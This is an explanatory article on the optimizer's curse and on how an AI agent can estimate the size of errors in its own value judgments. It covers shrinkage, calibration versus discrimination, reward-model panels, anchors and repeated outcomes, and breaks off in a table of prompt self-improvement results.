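# Estimating the Uncertainty of an AI Agent's Own Value Judgments

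## Why does an agent need to know how large its errors are?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents list several possible actions, assign each one a value estimate, which is a number for how good its consequences will be, and take the action with the highest estimate. Each action also has a true value, which the agent never sees. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) takes this to be the figure that an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The agent's error is the difference between its estimate and the true value.

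In *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the agent is a language model that works through household chores, shopping tasks and negotiations, all in text. At each step it proposes five actions. A world model, which is trained or prompted to predict what will happen next, predicts the result of each. The language model then rates each predicted result from 1 to 10, and the agent takes the action whose result it rated highest. In a test in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the score was instead an estimated probability that the task would end in success. Errors can enter this kind of procedure both when the agent predicts a result and when it rates one.

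Every estimator makes errors. Even if an agent's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the errors don't cancel out, because the agent acts on the highest estimate rather than a random one.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent is choosing among three actions, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same action, each with a fresh error, would average out to the true value. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 1. If the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, even though the action's true value is 0.

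This is Smith and Winkler's opening case, and they named the effect the optimizer's curse. The highest-rated option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the sum of an option's true value and an error, so an agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an option with a large positive error. Here the three options have the same true value, so the errors alone determine which one the agent picks.

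The average disappointment grows with the number of options. With two equal options it is 0.56 standard deviations, with four it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig that gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options. Listing thirty candidate actions takes a language model little compute, so this is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve an agent by having it consider more of them.

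An agent overestimates its choice less when the options really differ in value, though the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. They spaced the three true values evenly, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and left the errors as before. Their original disappointment figures for this case came from a faulty simulation, and they replaced them in a 2007 correction to the paper. With Δ equal to one standard deviation of the error, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average (the original figure was 0.22). The overestimate is 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3.

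The general proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes two steps. First, the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, so that option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. Its true value is no higher than the best option's, so its overestimate is at least as large. Second, the best option's overestimate averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and the agent's choice does not affect which option is truly best. The picked option's overestimate therefore averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that it averages exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option.

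If the agent misjudges something that affects every option equally, the error is harmless here, because all the scores rise or fall together and no option gains on the others. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each either high or low by a fixed amount. With independent errors, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the agent picks a high one. With perfectly correlated errors, both are high half the time and both are low half the time, so the curse disappears. An error about a single option still changes how that option compares with the others, even if many judges make the same error.

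An agent can overestimate the value of its chosen action without choosing badly. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) places the problem in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. In the case of three worthless actions, the agent expects too much but loses nothing by its choice, since any other would have been as bad. The overestimate can still do damage at earlier steps of a plan. If the agent values today's step by the best action it foresees for tomorrow, it carries tomorrow's inflated maximum into today's score. Gelman gives the example of a decision tree whose total value comes out too high for this reason. Q-learning, a standard method by which agents learn action values from experience, has the same fault because each update uses the maximum of the current estimates for the next step.

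Gelman's reassurance fails when some estimates are more error-prone than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those nine labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of them are higher than 50, and anyone who picks the box with the highest label takes the one marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

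### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each value estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. The simplest version assumes normal distributions throughout and uses five quantities:

- μ is the action's true value, which the agent wants to know.
- m is the prior mean, the average true value of actions of this kind before the agent has looked at this one.
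- τ² is the prior variance, the average squared distance of those true values from m. It measures how much actions really differ.
- V is the agent's value estimate for the action.
- σ² is the error variance, the average squared distance between value estimates and true values once any constant bias is removed.

The last of these is the quantity this whole subject turns on.

Before the estimate, the probability of a given μ is proportional to exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²). Given μ, the probability of seeing the estimate V is proportional to exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two. The product is another normal curve, and its mean sits at its peak, where the two pulls balance:

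(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean, the best estimate of the action's value once the agent has taken both sources into account:

posterior mean = m + w(V − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If the errors are tiny compared with the real differences between actions, w is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. If they are huge, w is close to 0 and the agent relies almost entirely on the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it moves an estimate toward a prior average, and moves it further when the error variance is larger.

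Suppose the agent must choose between two actions, with m = 0 and τ² = 4. It estimates the value of A at 10, with an error variance of 9, and the value of B at 7, with an error variance of 1. The weight is 4/13 for A and 4/5 for B, so the estimate for A shrinks to about 3.1 and the estimate for B to 5.6. The agent should take B, even though its original estimate for B was lower.

| Error variance the agent assumes | A (estimate 10) | B (estimate 7) | Choice |
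|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for A, 1 for B | 3.1 | 5.6 | B |
| 1 for both | 8.0 | 5.6 | A |
| 9 for both | 3.1 | 2.2 | A |

The agent in the middle row has the right prior and does the mathematics correctly. Its only mistake is to underestimate the error variance of A. As a result, it picks A and expects a value of 8, but A is worth 3.1 on average and B is worth 5.6. A rough estimate of the variance would do, because the agent chooses B as long as it puts A's error variance above about 3.1, but understating the variance by a factor of three is enough to reverse the choice.

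Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the disappointment and also improves the decisions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues this from the definition of the posterior mean, which is the average true value given everything the agent has seen. The option with the highest posterior mean therefore has the highest average true value, and no other way of using the same estimates can do better on average. This guarantee depends on the agent's assumptions matching the world. If the agent's prior is much too wide, it will set w too close to 1, barely shrink its estimates, and suffer the curse again.

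So the agent needs τ² as well as σ², but it only has to learn σ² separately because it can observe their sum. If the errors are independent of the true values, unbiased estimates of many actions have a variance of τ² + σ². When that variance is 13, the actions might differ a little and the errors be large (τ² = 4, σ² = 9), which makes w 0.31. Or the actions might differ a lot and the errors be small (τ² = 12, σ² = 1), which makes w 0.92. The estimates look the same in both cases, so the agent has to get σ² from another source, which is the hard part. It can then subtract σ² from the total variance to get τ².

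In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) had a source for σ², and their results show how much the correction can matter. They used AI agents to rewrite a mental-health chatbot's instructions over eight rounds. In each round they tested up to three new versions on randomly assigned users and kept the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, or kept the old version if none did better. The winners' measured gains multiplied together to an improvement of 29.4%, which shrinkage reduced to 13.2%. The candidates' true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, while the average standard error of a measurement was about 3, so noise was larger than the real differences. Shrinkage also changed the order of the winners. The first round's winner fell from +5.91% (standard error 5) to +1.63%, while the fifth round's fell from +5.12% (standard error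 2.43) to +2.56%.

Zhu and colleagues could calculate those standard errors from the records of the users in each test, but an agent that has only thought about an action has no such records from which to calculate the error in its estimate.

### When all the errors are the same size

If every option has the same error variance and the same prior, w is the same for all of them and shrinkage doesn't change their order. In the table above, A ranks above B whether both variances are 1 or both are 9. An agent that only ranked its options could then ignore the size of its errors.

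Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, reach a compatible result for experiments that compare several treatments. They separate the error in forecasting the winner's performance from regret, the loss from deploying something other than the best treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks. In their simulations, which gave every treatment the same variance, picking the treatment with the highest average limited regret best wherever the treatments truly differed. But the highest average was a much worse forecast when the treatments were close.

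The forecast matters when the agent compares its winner with an option whose value it already knows, which is often doing nothing. Berman and colleagues call the commercial version of this comparison "champion-challenger", in which a company wants to know whether the new winner beats its well-tested product by enough to pay for the switch.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, actions of this kind do harm on average (m = −2), and τ² is still 4. The agent's best idea has an estimate of +1. With an error variance of 1, the estimate shrinks to +0.4 and the agent should act, but with an error variance of 9, it shrinks to about −1.1 and the agent should do nothing. The ideas rank the same in both cases, but an estimate must exceed 0.5 to justify acting in the first and 4.5 in the second.

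An agent can make an unbiased forecast of its chosen option's value without knowing σ². It makes two estimates of every option, chooses by one and forecasts by the other. The choice favors options that the first estimate happens to overrate, but those errors don't carry over to the second, so the forecast is right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof, and data scientists use the same method when they pick a model on one set of data and test it on another. However, the agent chooses using only half its information and doesn't account for which options are error-prone, so in the two-action example it would still tend to choose A. The errors in the two estimates must also be independent, which is hard to achieve when both come from the same model.

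### Spread of outcomes, error and bias

People use "uncertainty" for at least three things that call for different treatment, and only one of them is σ².

The error in a value estimate is different from the spread of possible outcomes. A bet on a fair coin that pays 100 or nothing has widely spread outcomes, but anyone can work out that its average is 50, so the estimate has no error and needs no shrinking. A sealed envelope containing a fixed sum has only one possible outcome, yet a guess at the sum may be badly off. Smith and Winkler separate error from spread by treating the realized value of a choice as a random draw around its true value. An agent may have reasons to avoid widely spread outcomes, but those depend on its attitude to risk, not on the error variance.

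In practice, an error in an agent's value estimate is easy to confuse with chance, because a single outcome reflects both. If an agent estimates an action's value at 50 and receives nothing, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been exactly right for an action that yields 100 or nothing on a coin toss.

A constant bias is simpler to correct, because the agent can subtract it. It doesn't change how actions rank against each other, but it distorts any comparison with an alternative whose value is known. Suppose an agent overrates three actions by 1, 3 and 5. Its bias is the average error, 3. Subtracting that leaves errors of −2, 0 and 2, so the error variance is 8/3, or about 2.7. If the agent instead averaged the squares of the raw errors, it would get 11.7, which is the error variance plus the square of the bias. Using that number as σ² would make it shrink its estimates far too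 much.

An agent that overrates one class of action and judges the others correctly can't fix this by subtracting a constant from every estimate. Unless it knows which class it overrates, the uneven bias counts toward σ² like any other error.

### Calibration and discrimination

When an action's value is its chance of success, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, the value estimate is a probability forecast, and its error can be measured the way forecasters measure theirs. Most of the evidence on how well AI systems judge themselves uses these measures.

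Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability come true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

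Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

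Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 tasks an 80% chance of success, and 80 succeed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help distinguish the tasks that succeeded from the 20 that failed. Suppose also that 75 of the tasks had a 96% chance of success (72 succeeded) and the other 25 had a 32% chance (8 succeeded). The table compares this forecaster with two others who could tell the two kinds of task apart.

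| Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 96% for the 75, 32% for the 25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.083 |
| 60% for the 75, 50% for the 25 | 0.315 | 0.875 | 0.189 |

The middle forecaster knew the exact chance of every task and still has a Brier score of 0.083, because outcomes are random and even a task with a 96% chance sometimes fails. The person who always says 80% faces the same randomness and scores 0.160. The difference, 0.077, is the average squared distance between the stated 80% and the true chances. Since this forecaster has no constant bias, that is also their error variance, σ². A forecaster can therefore have an ECE of zero and still have a considerable σ².

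Which measure matters depends on the decision. An agent that gave every action an 80% chance of success would have no basis for choosing among them. An agent that estimated 60% for one kind of task and 50% for another could still choose correctly between the two. But if the first kind actually had a 96% chance of success, the agent would wrongly turn it down for an alternative with a known 70% chance.

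Calibration is also different from unbiasedness. An unbiased estimator is right on average over repeated estimates of the same action, while a calibrated one is right on average over all the actions that receive the same estimate. The raw scores in the two-action example are unbiased but badly calibrated, because actions that score 10 with an error variance of 9 are worth 3.1 on average. Shrinkage with the correct σ² turns unbiased scores into calibrated ones. A forecast that is already calibrated for the cases at hand needs no further shrinking, even if it contains almost no information, like the constant 80% forecast.

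Discrimination is harder to add afterwards, because no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can improve it. Real agents can discriminate poorly. Gao and colleagues took 195 pairs of actions available at the same moment and used repeated trials to estimate which action in each pair was more likely to lead to success. Their agent's value estimates put 57% of the pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that in one maze task, the top-scored plan at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one drawn at random.

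## What data can reveal the size of an agent's errors?

An agent that understates its error variance can expect far too much of the action it picks, even if it is right about everything else. Suppose it chooses among ten actions whose true values have a variance of 1 around the prior mean, and its estimates have an error variance of 4. The estimates then have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the chosen action's estimate is about 3.4 above the prior mean. The correct weight on that difference is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the action's true value averages about 0.7 above the prior mean. An agent that believes its error variance is 0.4 uses a weight of 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and expects about 2.5 above the prior mean.

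The mistake doesn't change the order of the ten actions, but it matters if there is also a safe option, certain to be worth 1 more than the prior mean. An agent with the correct variance would reject the safe option only for an action whose estimate is more than 5 above the prior mean, and the highest of the ten estimates is that high about 12% of the time. The mistaken agent would do so for any estimate more than 1.4 above it, a threshold the highest estimate exceeds about 95% of the time.

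After setting out the Bayesian correction, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions it requires are supposed to come from. An agent has several kinds of data about σ², but most reveal only part of it.

### Estimates of many actions

The easiest data to collect are the agent's own estimates, but their variance across actions reveals only the sum τ² + σ², which is 5 in the example. Estimates for a million actions would typically give that sum to within about 0.01, but would still not show how much of it is τ² and how much is σ².

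An agent can make matters worse by estimating τ² through subtraction. If it subtracts its mistaken 0.4 from the observed 5, it gets a τ² of 4.6 and sets the weight at 0.92. It then expects about 3.2 from an action worth 0.7.

Independent replicates solve the problem, as *Empirical Bayes mean estimation with nonparametric errors via order statistic regression* (2019) notes for the case where true values and errors are both normal. Suppose the agent estimates the value of every action twice, with independent errors. The two estimates share only the true value, so their covariance across actions is τ². Their difference contains only the errors and has a variance of 2σ², so half the average squared difference is σ². In the example, this gives τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. The agent doesn't need to know the shape of the error distribution. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate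 signals* (2020) shows that two repetitions are enough to separate the quantity of interest from noise of any distribution, as long as extreme values of that quantity are rare.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If a language model wrongly predicts what an action will do, it will probably make the same error when asked again.

### Several estimates of one action

An estimator's error about an action consists of shared error, which is common to all the estimators, and individual error, which differs between them. The estimators can be different models or repeated samples from one model. Both kinds of error are specific to a single action, so either can change which action ranks highest.

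Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what a panel of J judges reveals about each part. The judges in their experiments are reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score how good a response is. In the simplest case, judge j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the shared error and uⱼ the individual error, and all the parts are independent and average zero. The panel's estimate is the mean of the J scores. Its error is c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Averaging divides the variance of the individual errors by J and does nothing to c:

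Var(mean error) = Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. Each score is the true value plus c plus uⱼ, and the mean is the true value plus c plus ū. Subtracting the mean from a score cancels both the true value and c, which leaves uⱼ − ū. The average square of this is Var(individual) minus the variance of ū, so

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(individual)

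Shared error therefore increases the error of the panel's estimate but not the disagreement among its judges. The table compares two panels of five judges, in which every judge has an error variance of 4.

| Panel of five | Var(shared) | Var(individual) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges that mostly make the same errors | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Judges that make separate errors | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

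The judges that make separate errors disagree four times as much as the other panel, but their average has a quarter of the error variance. An agent that used disagreement as its σ² would therefore trust the less accurate panel more.

Afrin and Shihab also express the loss as an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. For the judges that mostly make the same errors, ρ is 0.75, so the five are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and a thousand would be equivalent to 1.33.

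The error variance of the mean, v, also sets an upper limit on the optimizer's curse. Suppose the agent picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Afrin and Shihab prove that the agent then overrates its pick by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any offset the judges apply to all candidates. With ten candidates, the limit is 3.8 for the judges that mostly make the same errors and 1.9 for those that make separate errors. The limit is loose. In simulations with normal errors, the average overestimate never exceeded 56% of it.

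Disagreement can also be misleadingly high. A judge that is stricter than the others in a given situation adds to the disagreement but doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers every candidate's score equally. Judges that use different scales also inflate disagreement, so the agent has to put their scores on a common scale before comparing them.

### Why shared error needs an anchor

No analysis of the judges' scores can overcome this limit. In their proof, Afrin and Shihab construct a second explanation for any set of scores. They choose a number h for each candidate, with the numbers averaging zero, then add h to the candidate's true value and subtract it from every judge's error on that candidate. Each score is a true value plus an error, so the scores and every statistic computed from them stay the same, even though the shared error has changed by −h.

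Suppose every judge on a panel rates three plans 4, 6 and 8. Those scores may be correct, or the plans may all be worth 6 and the judges may share a liking for some feature that the third plan has and the first lacks. More judges with the same liking would give the same scores.

To tell these cases apart, the agent needs either an assumption about how the errors arise or an anchor, which is a measure of true value obtained independently of the judges. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a method that assumes a statistical model of quality and of the judges' shared biases, so its answer is only as good as that model.

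Anchors have errors too. Subtracting an anchor with error η from a judge's score leaves the judge's error minus η. Every judge's apparent error then contains the same −η, so the anchor's noise looks exactly like error the judges share. It adds Var(η) to the apparent error variance of the panel's mean but doesn't change how much the judges disagree. An agent that relied on the result would shrink its estimates too much.

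Two independent anchors remove this artifact. The agent subtracts each anchor from the panel's mean, multiplies the two differences, and averages the product over many candidates:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

Here ē is the error of the panel's mean. The other products average zero because the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. As they raised the variance of the anchor noise from 0 to 1, the estimate from a single anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

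If the independence assumption fails, the estimate of shared error can be too high or too low. When the two anchors share an error that the judges lack, the calculation attributes it to the judges. When the anchors have the same error as the judges, the subtraction cancels it, and the agent concludes that there is little shared error. A second language model is a doubtful anchor because it may have the same errors as the judges. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

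### Tests on reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of one to four reward models on responses from two small language models, measuring the panels' errors against another reward model, the anchor. Four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen response's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. Because there was only one anchor, its noise counts as error shared by the panel, so the reward models may be more independent than they appear.

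The choice of anchor made a large difference. In another test, two reward models from different families served as anchors and scored the same responses. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model rated highly tended to get lower ratings from the other. An agent that measured its errors against either model would have had little reason to trust the resulting estimate. Open-ended questions also lack an exact check to show which anchor is better.

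Math answers do have such a check, and Afrin and Shihab used it to compare all 31 panels that five reward models can form. A very small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, of which about 3% were correct. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. Selecting answers by the full panel's average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using single judges. Penalizing candidates on which the judges disagreed increased this to 10.8%, a difference well within the noise.

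Finally, they tried to set a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance, using the exact check as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With scores between 0 and 1 and 80 pairs of candidates, the typical variance estimate was 0.017. The safety margin for having only 80 pairs was 0.61, so the guarantee was useless in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The guarantee needs so many because it assumes almost nothing about the errors, and an agent willing to accept a rough estimate would need far fewer.

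### One outcome per case

When an action's value is its chance of success, the agent's estimate can be checked against the outcome. An action with a true chance p of success yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its outcome equals p on average and is independent of the agent's error. But each outcome is very noisy, and most actions happen only once.

Let q be the agent's stated probability, and let E[p|q] be the average true chance among all the cases to which it gives that q. The error q − p is the sum of q − E[p|q] and E[p|q] − p. Among cases with the same q, the difference E[p|q] − p averages zero, so the cross term drops out when one squares the sum and averages:

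E[(q − p)²] = E[(q − E[p|q])²] + E[Var(p|q)]

If the agent has no constant bias, the left side is σ². *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the two parts on the right the calibration loss and the grouping loss. Calibration loss is the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Grouping loss is the variation in true chances among cases that the agent treats as equally likely to succeed. Calibration studies measure only the calibration loss, so they give a lower bound on the agent's squared error.

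Suppose an agent predicts a 50% chance of success for every task, but the true chance is 20% for half of the tasks and 80% for the rest. Half of the tasks succeed, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. Yet each forecast is off by 0.3, so the error variance is 0.09. If every task had a true chance of 50%, the error variance would be 0, but half of the tasks would still succeed. The Brier score would be 0.25 in both cases. Someone who saw one outcome per task, and had no other way to tell the tasks apart, could not distinguish the two cases.

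The 50% is calibrated for these tasks and needs no shrinking, but the hidden variance means it can become miscalibrated if the mix of tasks changes. If four tasks in five are the hard kind, the average chance drops to 32% while the agent still says 50%. If every task had a true chance of 50%, changing the mix would not affect the average.

Hidden variance can also lead to bad choices on familiar tasks, depending on the alternative. An agent that says 50% will turn down every task for an alternative with a known 60% chance. It gives up 20 percentage points on each of the 80% tasks, or an average of 10 across all the tasks. If the alternative has a known 90% chance, the agent is right to refuse every task and loses nothing by not knowing which are which. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) finds more generally that grouping loss is most likely to cause bad decisions when the calibrated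 probability is close to the threshold for acting.

An agent can detect part of the grouping loss if it has other information about the cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases with the same confidence, sort them into groups by their features, and compare the groups' success rates. If cases rated 70% split into equal groups that succeed 60% and 80% of the time, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. This is again a lower bound because the comparison misses variation inside each group, though a finer grouping can raise the bound. The method must correct for chance differences between small groups and for slight differences in confidence, which would change success rates even if the forecasts were perfect. After both corrections, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in widely used vision and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

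### Repeated outcomes

Two outcomes for each case can show whether a model is uncertain because the cases are ambiguous or because it can't tell them apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans might all be ambiguous, with any doctor equally likely to say yes or no. Or half of them might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell which is which. With one opinion per scan, both situations produce the same data. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree about half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear. The table applies this to tasks that an agent attempts twice.

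| True chances behind a stated 50% | Error variance | Both attempts succeed | Both fail | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every task | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% for half, 80% for half | 0.09 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0% for half, 100% for half | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) calculates an error variance from such pairs by averaging (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), where y₁ and y₂ are outcomes of the same case. The outcomes are independent and each averages p, so the product averages (p − q)², the squared error. For a stated 50%, the product is 0.25 when the outcomes match and −0.25 when they differ. In the table's middle row, 68% match and 32% differ, so the average is 0.25 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.09. This is the two-anchor calculation with each outcome serving as an anchor.

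Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, show how to use pairs to correct an agent's own error estimate. The agent reports both a probability and a variance, which might come from disagreement in an ensemble (several models that answer the same question). Among past cases with similar reports, the average of y₁ estimates the mean of the true chance p, and the average of y₁y₂ estimates the mean of p². Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the real variance, which replaces the reported one. In the same middle row this is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. The method adds a little random noise to the agent's reports. Its error falls roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method could do much better in this setting.

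Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, showing it the first before it predicts the second. If the model's forecast already matches the true probability for each question, seeing the first answer should not change it. But if the model forecasts 50% for every task in an equal mix of tasks with 20% and 80% chances of success, it should raise its forecast to 68% after a success, because success suggests an easier task. Multiplying the original forecast by the increase gives the error variance: 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. After training, this calculation needs no real outcomes for a new case, because the model can be given a hypothetical success as the first answer.

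The test used images that had each been labeled by more than 50 people, enough to estimate closely the true share of people choosing each label. It compared the results with those of an ensemble of eight separately trained networks. The numbers below are sums over all the labels.

| Test | Method | Error variance it reported | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 |
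| Original images | Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Scrambled images, extra labels | Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Scrambled images, extra labels | Best model trained on pairs | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, but the disagreement among its eight networks didn't change. The networks were failing in the same way, and under the formula for disagreement, errors they share don't increase it.

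Johnson and colleagues also tried the method on a simple agent that learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the agent could see it only half the time. When the agent couldn't see the patch, the method rejected routes that might cross it and chose safe ones.

The guarantees hold only if the model predicts pairs well. In a test on statements about the digits of π, a confidence measure that should never exceed 1 occasionally reached about 10,000. This tended to happen when the model produced a malformed answer unlike anything in its training data.

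Repeated outcomes are easy to get when an agent can restart a task, as in a game or a software test, but impossible to get for many actions that matter. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, which happens once. If the agent pairs similar cases instead and their true chances differ, the product measures only the part of the error that the two cases share, which on average again gives too low a figure. Repeats that are not independent make the figure too high. If a server failure ruins both attempts at a task, for example, the matching outcomes look like evidence of a large error in the forecast.

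### When the error variance is itself uncertain

In practice an agent will have only a rough idea of σ², which may differ between actions. Suppose the prior mean is 0, τ² is 1, and each action's error variance is equally likely to be 0.4 or 7.6. The average is 4, as in the example with ten actions. An estimate far from the prior mean is much more likely if the variance is large, so the estimate itself is evidence about which variance applies. The agent should use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the two variances, then average the two shrunken estimates, weighting each by the updated probability of its variance.

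| Estimate | Posterior mean if σ² is known to be 4 | Posterior mean if σ² is 0.4 or 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Using the average variance shrinks moderate estimates too much and extreme ones too little, and it can also rank the actions in the wrong order. An agent that allows for both variances prefers an action it rates 2 to one it rates 4, because a rating of 4 probably comes from a large error. It would prefer the higher-rated action only if that rating were above about 6.4. Uncertainty about the variance can therefore change the agent's choice even when it has the same prior information about the reliability of every estimate.

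With a smooth prior over the error variance, errors typically follow a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, such as Student's t. If the true values are normally distributed, then as an estimate grows without limit, it loses its influence and the posterior mean of the true value returns to the prior mean.

An agent can learn more about the size of its errors by estimating each action's value several times and measuring the spread, but a few repeats give a poor measurement. For normal errors, the standard error of a variance estimate from J repeats is √(2/(J − 1)) times the true variance, or 100% of it with three repeats and 47% with ten. Some actions will get three nearly identical estimates by luck. If the agent treats that small spread as accurate, it will hardly shrink those estimates, and it will unduly favor any of those actions whose estimates are too high.

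Lu and Stephens (2019), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of normal means*, found that replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution can perform poorly in this situation. They instead shrink each error estimate toward what is typical of the whole set, and then shrink the values. *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (2026) assumes no particular prior for the values and variances, and allows the two to be related. Allowing that relationship would suit an agent whose most ambitious plans are also the hardest to judge.

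These methods still need a variance estimate for every action, but repeated samples from one model measure only individual error. The agent has to estimate the size of its shared error from past cases where it had an anchor.

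## Does the correction work when outcomes can be measured?

Some AI systems choose among options that they can test on questions with known answers. Hu and Tang (2026) studied such a choice in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen, a family of openly available language models. Each model repeatedly rewrites the instruction that tells it how to do a task and keeps the version that scores best. An instruction's estimated value is its accuracy on a small set of questions, and its true value is its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The error comes from which questions happen to be in the set, so anyone with the results can calculate the error's variance.

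Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and lasts 20 rounds. In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stays the same throughout the run. Under the usual rule, greedy acceptance, the best new version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. They fixed their main hypotheses in writing before the first run and did eight runs per condition.

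The tasks were to sort questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sort messages to a bank by what the customer wants (Banking77), and solve grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points. "Excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
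|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
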